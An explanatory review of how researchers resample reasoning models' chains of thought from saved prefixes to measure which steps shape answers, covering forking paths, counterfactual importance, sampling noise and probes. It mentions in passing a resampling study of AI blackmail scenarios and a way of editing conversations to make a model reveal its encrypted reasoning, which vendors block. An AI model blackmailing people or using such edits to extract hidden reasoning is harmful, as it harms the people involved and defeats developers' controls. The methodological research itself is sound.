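# Does resampling from saved reasoning prefixes reveal genuine alternative reasoning in language models?

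## What does it mean to resample a model's reasoning from a saved point?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is the chain of thought, and one complete chain of thought is a trace. Resampling means cutting a trace at some point, keeping everything before the cut, and having the model write the rest again with new random draws. The user's prompt and the kept text together form the prefix. Each new continuation, including its final answer, is a branch.

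Researchers resample because a single trace is one of many the model could have produced for the same prompt. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that one sample is a poor basis for claims about what caused a model's answer. Nobody can write down the full distribution of possible traces, but anyone who can run the model can sample continuations from a chosen point. It is less clear whether the resulting branches are genuine alternative reasoning, partly because "genuine" can mean several things.

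### How a model writes, and why two runs differ

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Both the chain of thought and the answer are generated this way.

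Two settings, temperature and top-p, change the distribution before each draw. The program divides every token's score by the temperature, T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 favour tokens that were already likely, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token. With top-p, the program keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Macar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 in their experiments on decision-making.

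The spread of branches depends on both the model and these sampling settings. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A temperature of 0.7 changes these to roughly 70%, 26%, 4% and 0.5%. The top two now add up to a little over 95%, so a top-p of 0.95 discards the other two, and the program chooses between the first two at about 73% to 27%. No branch can then begin with the third token, which the model would choose 8% of the time without these adjustments.

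Two runs on the same prompt often begin with the same words. Once the model samples a different token in one run, the two runs have different inputs, so every later distribution can differ too. For example, if the model samples "Wait" early in one run and "So" at the same point in the other, it may do a recount only in the first.

### Why restoring the text restores the state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses the analogy of a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. Anything that carries over from one interval to the next has to be on the board. If someone wiped the board between two intervals and copied the same words back, the person would continue exactly as before.

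An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, works under the same constraint. Levy and colleagues write the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append the new token". M is a fixed function once the random seed counts as one of its inputs. It receives the sequence Sₖ and nothing else. A reader who knows the engineering may object that the model also keeps stored values for earlier tokens, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and that later steps use them. This is true, but the model computed those values from the tokens and would compute them again from the same tokens. The cache saves time and adds no information.

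The claim about branches follows from the rules of probability. For a prefix s and a continuation of n tokens y₁ … yₙ,

P(y₁ … yₙ | s) = p(y₁ | s) × p(y₂ | s, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | s, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends only on the prefix and the tokens written since the cut. Restoring s therefore restores the whole distribution over what follows, including the final answer, and each continuation is an independent draw from that distribution. Resampling does not reuse the random draws that produced the original ending, so it remains open whether a branch shows what the model would have written on that particular occasion.

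Restoring a model's state does not reveal how that state came about. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones needs the sequence so far, but the sequence does not reveal the program's method. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads. They conclude that the words in a chain of thought may work differently for the model than they read to a person. Resampled branches are still valid draws from the model's distribution even if the researcher has completely misunderstood the prefix, but any explanation of why the branches go where they go is then open to doubt.

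### A five-sentence solution, cut after sentence two

Take an invented problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? A model writes this trace:

1. I need to count the numbers that 4 or 6 divides.
2. There are 25 multiples of 4 up to 100.
3. There are 16 multiples of 6.
4. The 8 multiples of 12 are in both lists, so I subtract them once.
5. That gives 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

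A researcher keeps the prompt and sentences 1 and 2, deletes the rest, and has the model continue ten times. Suppose six branches follow the original method and answer 33, each in slightly different words. One branch lists the eight multiples of 6 that are not divisible by 4 (6, 18, 30 and so on), adds 8 to 25 and also reaches 33. Two branches do not subtract the overlap and answer 41. The last subtracts the number of multiples of 24 instead of multiples of 12 and answers 37.

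The shares of branches that end in each answer make up the prefix's outcome distribution, which here is 70% for 33, 20% for 41 and 10% for 37. Ten branches give only a rough estimate. When 7 out of 10 branches give an answer, a standard 95% interval for its true share runs from about 40% to 89%; for 70 out of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%. Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations per sentence in their study of blackmail scenarios. At that rate, a 50-sentence trace requires 5,000 continuations, and generating that many accounts for much of the method's practical difficulty.

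Moving the cut changes the result. If the cut comes after sentence 4, which has already dealt with the overlap, nearly every branch should end in 33. Comparing neighbouring cuts provides the data for measuring what a single step contributes.

### Where the text is not quite enough

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a model running on one is not the exact mathematical function that the argument so far has assumed. With ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, examines how this affects language models. Thinking Machines' engineers gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, where sampling should involve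 no randomness, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Thinking Machines found that the outputs differ because of how servers batch requests. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The more common explanation is that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. With software that keeps the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This software is slower. In a separate test, generating 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds with it, after some tuning, and 26 seconds without it.

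Restoring a saved prefix may not exactly reproduce the model's original internal values. The model processed the prefix one token at a time when first writing it, but may process it all in one pass after a restore. Unless the software prevents it, these two methods can add numbers in different orders and produce slightly different values. The same characters can also correspond to more than one sequence of tokens, especially around a cut, so a careful experimenter saves the tokens and not just the visible text.

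These rounding differences probably do little harm in most resampling studies. At a temperature of 0.7, random sampling should affect the text far more than an error in the last digits. The errors matter more to someone who wants to replay a trace exactly from a stored seed, or who works at a temperature of 0 and finds several branches where there should be one. Those branches appear when rounding decides between tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the number of different texts can depend on how many other people were using the server.

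Models that reason in hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network with no words attached, pose a deeper difficulty. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes such a vector repeatedly through the same block of layers before it writes anything. They gave it 260 four-choice questions, ran 30 passes for each, and measured after every pass how likely the model would be to choose each option if it stopped there. On a question about how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. They found reversals in 32% of cases with plausible wrong options, counting only those in which each option led for at least three passes in a row.

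The text of such a run contains only a question and an answer, so a researcher has no reasoning text to cut. The question still determines the probability of each answer, but no piece of text restores the state after the twelfth pass, when "fish" was ahead. A researcher could save the vector instead, but that would be a different technique. Cui and Ye acknowledge that the evidence comes from one small model and short questions. Still, the claim that text restores state would fail completely for a design that passed a vector instead of a token from step to step. Ordinary transformers have a mild form of the same limit, since the text does not record the many layers of computation that produce each token.

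### Who can cut a trace in late 2026

Resampling from a chosen sentence requires the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from part of it. Outside researchers now have neither for the leading closed models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Claude 4.6 and later models also don't accept prefilled text, which is text the user supplies as the start of the model's reply. More recent Claude models don't allow any change to temperature or top-p, and starting with the API version of 21 October 2026, a request that includes these settings at all fails on every Claude model.

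Anthropic returns the full reasoning in encrypted form so that a developer can send it back in the next turn of a conversation. For the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the request fails by default if anything earlier in the conversation has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could otherwise edit the conversation around an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and competitors could then train their own models on the result. The company acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses.

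OpenAI takes much the same position in its guide to reasoning models, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra. Its interface does not show the reasoning tokens, and users cannot read the items that carry reasoning from one call to the next. The exception is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* presents their raw chain of thought as material for analysis and safety research. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returns reasoning text through its hosted service, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. But according to a comment in the sample code, the service ignores this text when a user sends it back in a later turn, so users cannot always continue a trace they can read.

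Access was slightly better before. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead. But Anthropic's older documentation recommended prefilling only for ordinary replies and ruled it out when extended thinking was on, so users could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning but not restart it partway through.

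Researchers can still run coarser experiments on closed models. They can rerun the prompt from the beginning, or send the same conversation history twice and compare what the model does next. The second method can branch an agent's work between tool calls, but not between sentences. For resampling from a point inside the reasoning, the practical choice is a model with public weights. All four models in the blackmail study by Macar and colleagues have public weights, and they date from 2025 or earlier. For now, only the developers of the strongest closed models can check how far the study's results apply to those models.

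### Four things "genuine" can mean

A branch is genuine in one sense if the model had a real chance of producing it. Macar and colleagues call a change to a trace on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if the text comes from a person, another model or a different context. A branch sampled from an untouched trace, with the settings that produced the trace, meets this standard almost automatically. If the researcher first inserts a handwritten sentence, such as "Maybe the overlap doesn't matter", the model still writes what follows, but it continues from a point it might never have reached.

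Someone who asks for alternative reasoning usually also wants it to differ in content. In the counting example, the six branches that repeat the original method differ only in wording. The branch that lists the leftover multiples of 6 reaches the same answer by a different method. The two that end in 41 use the original method but skip a step. Grouping the branches by final answer would put the new method with the rewordings and separate the two that skip a step, so whether the answers match doesn't establish whether the reasoning differed.

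The reasoning must also cause the outcome. A model might have effectively settled on 33 by the end of sentence 2 and then written a derivation to match. Ten such branches could contain ten different arguments, none of which affected the answer. Reading the text cannot rule this out, so one has to remove or change a step and see whether the answers change. Even then, the model may write the missing step again later.

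Branches vary in how much they depend on their prefix. Sentence 2 of the example gives the number of multiples of 4 up to 100 as 25, which almost any attempt at the problem would work out. If ten fresh attempts from the prompt alone produced the same mix of 33, 41 and 37, the saved point would have contributed nothing, and the branches would be alternatives to the whole solution rather than specifically to the reasoning after the cut. By contrast, a handwritten prefix with a false count might steer every branch to the same wrong answer. The branches would then depend heavily on text that the model would never have written.

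## How does branching measure what one step does?

Researchers can compare a model's answers from just before and just after a step by making it answer immediately at each point, or by letting it continue reasoning until it answers on its own. The same step can look decisive under one procedure and irrelevant under the other.

### Making the model answer at once

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when someone cuts its reasoning short. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used forced answers to look for post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion has become inevitable. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The team cut every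 chain after each sentence in turn, asked for the most likely answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the complete chain.

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the answers depended on the chain of thought had little relation to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except AQuA.

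Forced answers take little compute, since each cut needs only a few new tokens, and researchers still use them. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read the model's scores for the possible answers at the end of every reasoning step to follow an answer as it forms.

The earlier counting problem, cut after sentence 2, shows the weakness of the procedure most clearly. The model has written down only the 25 multiples of 4. If it must answer there, it may say 25, or guess. Suppose it says 33 in 10 of 100 attempts. Branches from the same cut reached 33 seven times in ten, because the model usually went on to write the missing steps. A forced answer measures what the model can work out immediately from the text so far, while branches measure where the text is likely to lead. Forced answers would therefore make sentences 3 and 4 appear responsible for nearly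 all of the increase in the chance of reaching 33, even though the branches show that 33 was already the likely outcome before the model wrote either sentence.

Lanham and colleagues also ran a test that let the model keep reasoning. Another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The final answers changed more than they had under forced answering on all eight sets. On a scale where 0 means that the answer never changes, AQuA scored 0.52 with mistakes and 0.44 with forced answers, and the easiest science set scored 0.07 and 0.02. However, the two tests differ in more than one way, because the second allows further reasoning and also inserts an error that the model did not write.

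### Branching at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, asked whether a single token can redirect everything that follows. Their method, forking paths analysis, starts from one base trace, which they generate by always taking the most likely next token. At each position, they list up to ten tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. For each token, they keep the text before that position, insert the token, and sample 30 continuations. A second model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

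Every alternative gets 30 continuations however likely it is, so a plain count would give rare tokens too much influence. The remedy is a weighted average:

O(t) = Σ p(w) × O(t, w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at position t, O(t, w) is the outcome distribution of the branches that begin with w, and the sum runs over the tokens on the list. Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their branches reach the right answer 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. The weighted share of right answers is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.02, or 68%, whereas an unweighted average would give 50%.

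The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its probability. This is correct for an average over every continuation the model could write. For sampled continuations, an unweighted count is a better estimate, because likely continuations already appear more often in the sample and weighting them would count their probability twice.

Calculating O(t) at every position gives a curve for each possible answer, and a forking point appears as a sudden bend or jump. To find these points, the team measured how far O(t) had moved from its starting distribution at each position. They then fitted straight segments to those distances and accepted that there was a break when the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9.

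In one of their examples, the model must identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and from then on nearly every branch ended in Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in a different year. A fork in a problem about electricity use is harder to interpret. After an opening bracket, the most likely answer was $3,528, and after the word "by" it was $504. Both are wrong, although the right answer, 21, had been the most likely at the beginning.

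The analysis found at least one fork in 63% of the tasks that asked for the last letters of four names, 43% of general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, 27% of GSM8k maths problems, and none of the coin-flip puzzles. These figures cover only the path that the base trace took, so the team also calculated the chance that a trace would reach the end without sampling any token that leads to a very different set of outcomes. For a question with two possible answers, "very different" means a shift of at least 42 percentage points. The average chance of avoiding every such token was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Tiny risks at each token can produce such figures. If each token has a 1% chance of diverting the outcome, a 100-token text avoids diversion only 37% of the time.

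All of these experiments used GPT-3.5, which predates reasoning models and wrote much shorter answers than they do. The experiments covered about 30 questions per task, partly because each base trace took roughly a million tokens, or $2, to analyse. A modern trace of several thousand tokens would cost far more to analyse this way.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

Working with sentences makes it practical to study longer traces. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with public weights. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong one. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

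For each sentence, the team sampled 100 branches from the prefix that stops just before it, so that the model writes a replacement sentence and continues. They sampled another 100 branches starting just after the original sentence. A sentence has high counterfactual importance if the two sets end in different answers. The analysis leaves out the part of a trace where more than 98% of branches agree, since no sentence there can change much.

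Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences into eight types with the help of GPT-4o and compared forced answers with branches. Calculations had the largest effect on the outcome under forced answering. Under branching, plans and what they call uncertainty management, which includes expressions of doubt and decisions to go back, had larger effects than recalled facts and calculations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

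The difference makes sense if plans lead to calculations. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will probably do the arithmetic, so the outcome shifts at the decision. Under forced answering, the decision makes little difference until the arithmetic is written out. For example, in one trace the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is one too many because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The share of branches that reach the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps in sentence 13, where the model proposes to calculate the number's decimal value. A forced answer at that point is never right, and the model does not write "19 bits" until sentence 41.

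Branching can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues counted how often a later sentence, or something close to it, appeared when the original sentence was kept, and subtracted how often it appeared when that sentence was replaced. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. Later in the trace, calculating a difference of 89 raised the chance of several subsequent doubts and checks by 16 to 28 points, so a calculation can affect what the model does next even when it doesn't decide the answer.

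These results were compared with two measurements taken inside the network. The first is how much attention a sentence receives from later ones, in the parts of the model that focus on a few sentences. The second is how the predictions for later text change when all attention to a sentence is blocked. Both correlated positively with the branching results, but the average correlations were only about 0.2, rising to 0.34 for the blocking method on sentences fewer than five apart. This gives the branching results some support but hardly confirms their ranking of individual sentences.

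Two features of the design limit what the ranking of sentence types shows. The model solves the tested problems only some of the time, and no sentence would have much importance on a problem it always solves. Sentence types also tend to occur at different places in a trace. Checks come mostly in the second half and final answers at the end, when less of the outcome is undecided, so part of a type's score may reflect its position.

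### Calculating counterfactual importance

Let S be the original sentence and T a replacement. A stands for the final answer when the model continues from S, and A′ for the final answer when it continues from T. The formula is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where T ≉ S means that the replacement differs in meaning from the original. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

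D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose branches with the sentence end 80% right and 20% wrong, and branches with replacements end 50% right and 50% wrong. Then

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats

Identical distributions give a score of 0. The order matters, since putting the 80/20 distribution first would give 0.19. The score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt, so one that lowered the share of correct answers from 50% to 20% would also get 0.22. If replacements sometimes lead to an answer that never appears with the original sentence, the formula divides by zero, and an analyst has to add a small amount to the empty count. A high score also doesn't establish that the prefix beats the restart baseline, which is a fresh start with the same number of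 generated tokens.

The condition T ≉ S excludes branches in which the model writes nearly the same sentence again, which it often does. For example, if 90 of 100 branches repeat the sentence and 80% of those reach the right answer, while only 50% of the other ten do, then 77% of all the branches are right. Without the condition, the sentence's measured effect would be 3 percentage points (80% minus 77%) instead of 30 (80% minus 50%). Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered comparison may overestimate the effect of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar form. But as long as the rewordings lead to the same outcomes as the original, the unfiltered comparison underestimates the effect.

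The filter makes estimates less precise because it leaves fewer branches to count. A 50% share estimated from 100 branches has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. An 80% share from 100 branches has a standard error of 4 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points. The 30-point gap is then nearly five standard errors and very unlikely to be sampling noise. If only ten replacements pass the filter, the standard error of their share rises to 16 points, and the same gap is less than two standard errors. Bogdan and colleagues warn about estimates from fewer than ten replacements.

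Noise also raises the score, because a divergence can't be negative. For a sentence with no effect, a standard approximation puts the average score at about 0.01 nats with two possible answers and 100 branches on each side. With five roughly equally likely answers and only ten usable replacements, the average is about 0.2 nats, as large as the real effect in the example. According to Bogdan and colleagues, calculations produce fewer replacements with a different meaning than plans and doubts do. This noise should therefore inflate the scores of calculations most, so it can't explain why they were low.

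### Deciding that two sentences mean different things

The filter is a weaker part of the method. Bogdan and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. They compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and treat sentences that score below 0.8 as different. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, whatever the true proportion is.

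Such a filter can mistake rewordings for new content. In the example above, suppose that a third of the replacements that pass are rewordings, which lead to right answers 80% of the time. The replacement group then ends 60% right instead of 50%, and the score falls from 0.22 to 0.10 nats. Something like this may happen in the base-16 problem. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13, three of which led to wrong answers and two to right ones. One of the two successful replacements was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which is the same plan as the original in fewer words. If the filter counts it as different, sentence 13's score will be too low.

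The filter can also discard real changes as rewordings. "There are 16 multiples of 6" and "There are 17 multiples of 6" differ by one word, so a general-purpose embedding is likely to place them close together, but in the counting problem the second sentence leads to a wrong answer. This error should affect calculations most, because so much of their meaning is in the digits. The filter might therefore partly explain the finding that calculations matter less than plans. The second model's results can't rule this out, because the team used the same procedure for both models.

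*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence about these embeddings. The researchers trained classifiers to identify which steps of a mathematical solution a model can do without. Classifiers given all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings did worse than classifiers given the reasoning model's own activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers took activations from each step alone, without the preceding text. They conclude that methods which encode steps in isolation may miss important signals, and give Thought Anchors as an example. However, they tested how well classifiers predict importance, not how often the 0.8 cutoff misjudges a pair of sentences.

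A direct test would have people label a few hundred pairs in context, with particular attention to pairs that differ only in a number or a "not", and compare the labels with the filter's decisions. Repeating the analysis with several cutoffs would take less work. Bogdan and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered scores and found that the relationship between them varied substantially across sentences and sentence types, so the filter affects which sentences come out as important.

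Even a perfect filter would apply only to the replacement sentence. If the model skips a calculation in the replacement but does it three sentences later, the branches will still end in the same answer, and the calculation will look unimportant although the answer depends on it. Macar and colleagues address this by counting how many times they must resample a sentence before its content stops coming back. They call this count the sentence's resilience.

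### How much of the movement is noise?

An outcome curve for a 144-sentence trace contains more than 140 comparisons between neighbours. At 100 branches per sentence and a share near 50%, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if no sentence had any effect, chance alone would produce about seven jumps of 14 points or more on average. A researcher who searches the curve for its largest jumps will find some of these and can easily invent a reason for each.

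In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured this problem directly. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions from two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They drew 200 continuations for every alternative they considered, branching at each token for Llama and at each sentence for DeepSeek. For two of the questions, they drew 1,000 per alternative.

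With 20 continuations, the curves jump about. With 1,000, they are almost smooth, and the few sharp changes that remain are the forking points. The team measured the error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so 80/20 and 50/50 are 0.30 apart. If the jumps are only sampling noise, the error should fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, which is a line with a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slopes were −0.49 for the questions with 1,000 continuations and −0.48 for both models across the full set. At 200 continuations, estimates from separate runs differed by 0.045 on average, barely more than the 0.044 expected from sampling within a single run.

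Most of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens and sentences therefore came from taking too few samples. Real turning points remain when the sampling noise shrinks, so more branches make them easier to identify, but halving the error takes four times as many branches.

Bigelow and colleagues propose a way to use fewer branches. Their program finds likely forking points and divides the trace there. Within each stretch, it then pools the counts from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to the nearest. For the reasoning model, five branches per sentence with this smoothing were about as accurate as 25 without it. The gain shrinks as the number of branches grows, to only about 10% at 100 per sentence.

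Smoothing works because little changes between forks, so a smoothed curve isn't independent evidence that little changes there. Smoothing helped near moderate forks, but at the largest ones, which matter most, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw data. The outcome distribution moved by at least 0.20 at these forks. Sampling at wider intervals also increased the error near forks. With 30 continuations for each token, the error near a fork rose from 0.07 when the team sampled every fourth token to 0.16 when they sampled every sixteenth, which in effect missed the fork. The program's uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time contained it 48% to 64% of the time, and the authors advise against using them.

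These results come from small models choosing among four options, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. A larger model working through a proof for tens of thousands of tokens might have more forks, or a slow drift instead of flat stretches. The square-root law should carry over, because it holds whenever branches are independent draws. The finding that real changes are few and sharp has been shown only for these models and questions, and the authors say it remains to be tested elsewhere.

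### Predicting importance without branching

Reading the text is not a good substitute for branching, even though branching takes a lot of computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as the change in expected reward between resampling from before the step and resampling from after it, a score borrowed from reinforcement learning. Relatively few steps had a clear effect. Two sentences of self-checking in the same geometry solution can look equally important but have quite different effects. A language model acting as judge failed to identify the consequential steps precisely. Models fine-tuned for the task did reasonably well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on correct ones.

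In 2026, *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reported that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can reliably predict a step's importance as measured by resampling. A trained probe needs no branches, which reduces the compute required by many orders of magnitude.

Nikankin and colleagues found much the same for a different kind of importance. They deleted steps from correct solutions, added a phrase like "So the answer is", and kept deleting as long as at least four of five forced answers stayed correct. They counted the remaining steps as important. On a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%, probes identified these steps with at least 80% accuracy in five reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the text, reached at most 60%. The probes used only activations up to the end of each step, so the signal is present before the model writes anything that depends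 on the step. But the labels come from forced answers, and a plan that leads to a calculation may count as removable once the calculation is written.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* also concludes that if activations predict importance, then importance is probably a genuine property of the model's computation and not an artefact of the measurement. This seems premature, because Bogdan and colleagues could also recover a sentence's type from activations fairly well, and types differ in average importance. A probe that only recognised plans would therefore beat chance at predicting importance without detecting how a particular plan affects the answer. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this in their own setting by predicting importance from a step's length, position, category and other visible features, and did substantially worse than with the full probe. That makes such features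 a less likely explanation for the probe's success on removable steps, but doesn't rule them out for scores that come from resampling. Probes that predict resampling scores also learn from labels produced by branching, so they can learn the sentence filter's errors.

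## Does the saved reasoning constrain what comes next?

A prefix might rule out every other line of reasoning, so that no branch takes a different one, however many times the model continues. Or it might only make other lines less likely, in which case some branches do take them, and the prefix affects how many.

A hard constraint, in the literal sense, is almost impossible for an ordinary language model because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. There is always some chance that the next words are "Wait, that's wrong". Top-p sampling can exclude some tokens, but a change of direction can begin in many ways and at any later point. In practice, a constraint is hard if departures are too rare to observe, and how rare that is depends on how many branches a researcher samples. If all 8 branches from a prefix reach the same wrong answer, the true share of other answers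 could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 50 branches, the limit is about 6%.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes a hard constraint in an idealised "lock-in" model. The system first draws a hypothesis, h₀, that depends only on the question. It then writes its reasoning one token at a time, conditioning every token on h₀, and finally gives an answer and a confidence level. The proofs assume that h₀ alone determines whether the answer is correct. Under that assumption, more reasoning produces more text that agrees with h₀ and raises the stated confidence, but doesn't change the chance that the answer is correct. If real models worked this way, the branches resampled from any cut after h₀ would be either all correct or all wrong.

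The evidence for the lock-in model is thin. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions under four limits on the length of reasoning, with three runs each. The theory predicts that the mismatch between confidence and accuracy eventually grows as the model reasons for longer. But it fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the limit rose from about 128 tokens to 512 and 2,048. Hiremath and Hiremath also point to the same wrong answers appearing both without reasoning and with a little of it. But separate runs share only the question, so this repetition can't come from reasoning text the model had already written. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through. The lock-in model is still useful as an extreme case to compare with experiments that do restore a prefix.

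### Good and bad openings

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, tested how much the opening of a solution matters. They ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. For each problem, they generated four correct and four incorrect solutions, kept the first 15% of each one's tokens, and sampled eight continuations from every prefix.

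Accuracy fell by up to 27.5% when models continued from the openings of wrong solutions and rose by up to 20.2% when they continued from the openings of right ones. The largest fall was for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME. Adding "wait" and "however" after the openings of wrong solutions to encourage the model to reconsider recovered at most 9.2%.

The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but they are probably points. Elsewhere, it describes a rise from 35.42% to 53.44% as an improvement of 18.02%, which is the difference between the two figures. The relative change would be 51%.

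It is also unclear whether the paper always compares good and bad openings from the same problem. If every problem supplied four openings of each kind, the good and bad openings would come from equally difficult problems. But a model may fail some problems every time and solve others every time, and the paper does not explain how the team handled these. If problems that the model always fails supplied only bad openings, those openings would look worse than they are. If the team dropped such problems, the model's ordinary accuracy on the whole benchmark would be the wrong baseline for the rise and the fall.

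Even a clean comparison within one problem would need careful interpretation, because the researchers chose the openings by how the original solutions ended. Suppose that half of a model's openings on a problem lead to the right answer 80% of the time, and the other half 40% of the time. Two-thirds of its right solutions then come from the better openings, but only a quarter of its wrong ones do. New branches would succeed 67% of the time from the openings of right solutions and 50% of the time from the openings of wrong ones, a gap of 17 points, even though the worse openings still lead to the right answer 40% of the time.

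For any single problem, let V be the success rate of an opening and m the average of V over all the openings that the model writes. The expected success rates are

from openings of right solutions: m + Var(V) / m

from openings of wrong solutions: m − Var(V) / (1 − m)

and the gap between them is

Var(V) / (m × (1 − m))

where Var(V) is the variance of V. The bottom of the fraction is the total variance of an outcome that is either right or wrong. The gap is therefore the share of that variance that the opening accounts for. It is 0 if all openings are equally good and 1 under a hard constraint, where each opening leads always or never to the right answer.

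The figures from Sun and colleagues fall well short of a hard constraint. The largest changes they found were 27.5 and 20.2, so no model's gap can exceed their sum, 47.7 points, assuming both figures are points. Any mixing of easy and hard problems would tend to inflate the gap. The first 15% of a solution therefore accounted for less than half of the variation in whether the model solved the problem, which is still a lot for such a short opening.

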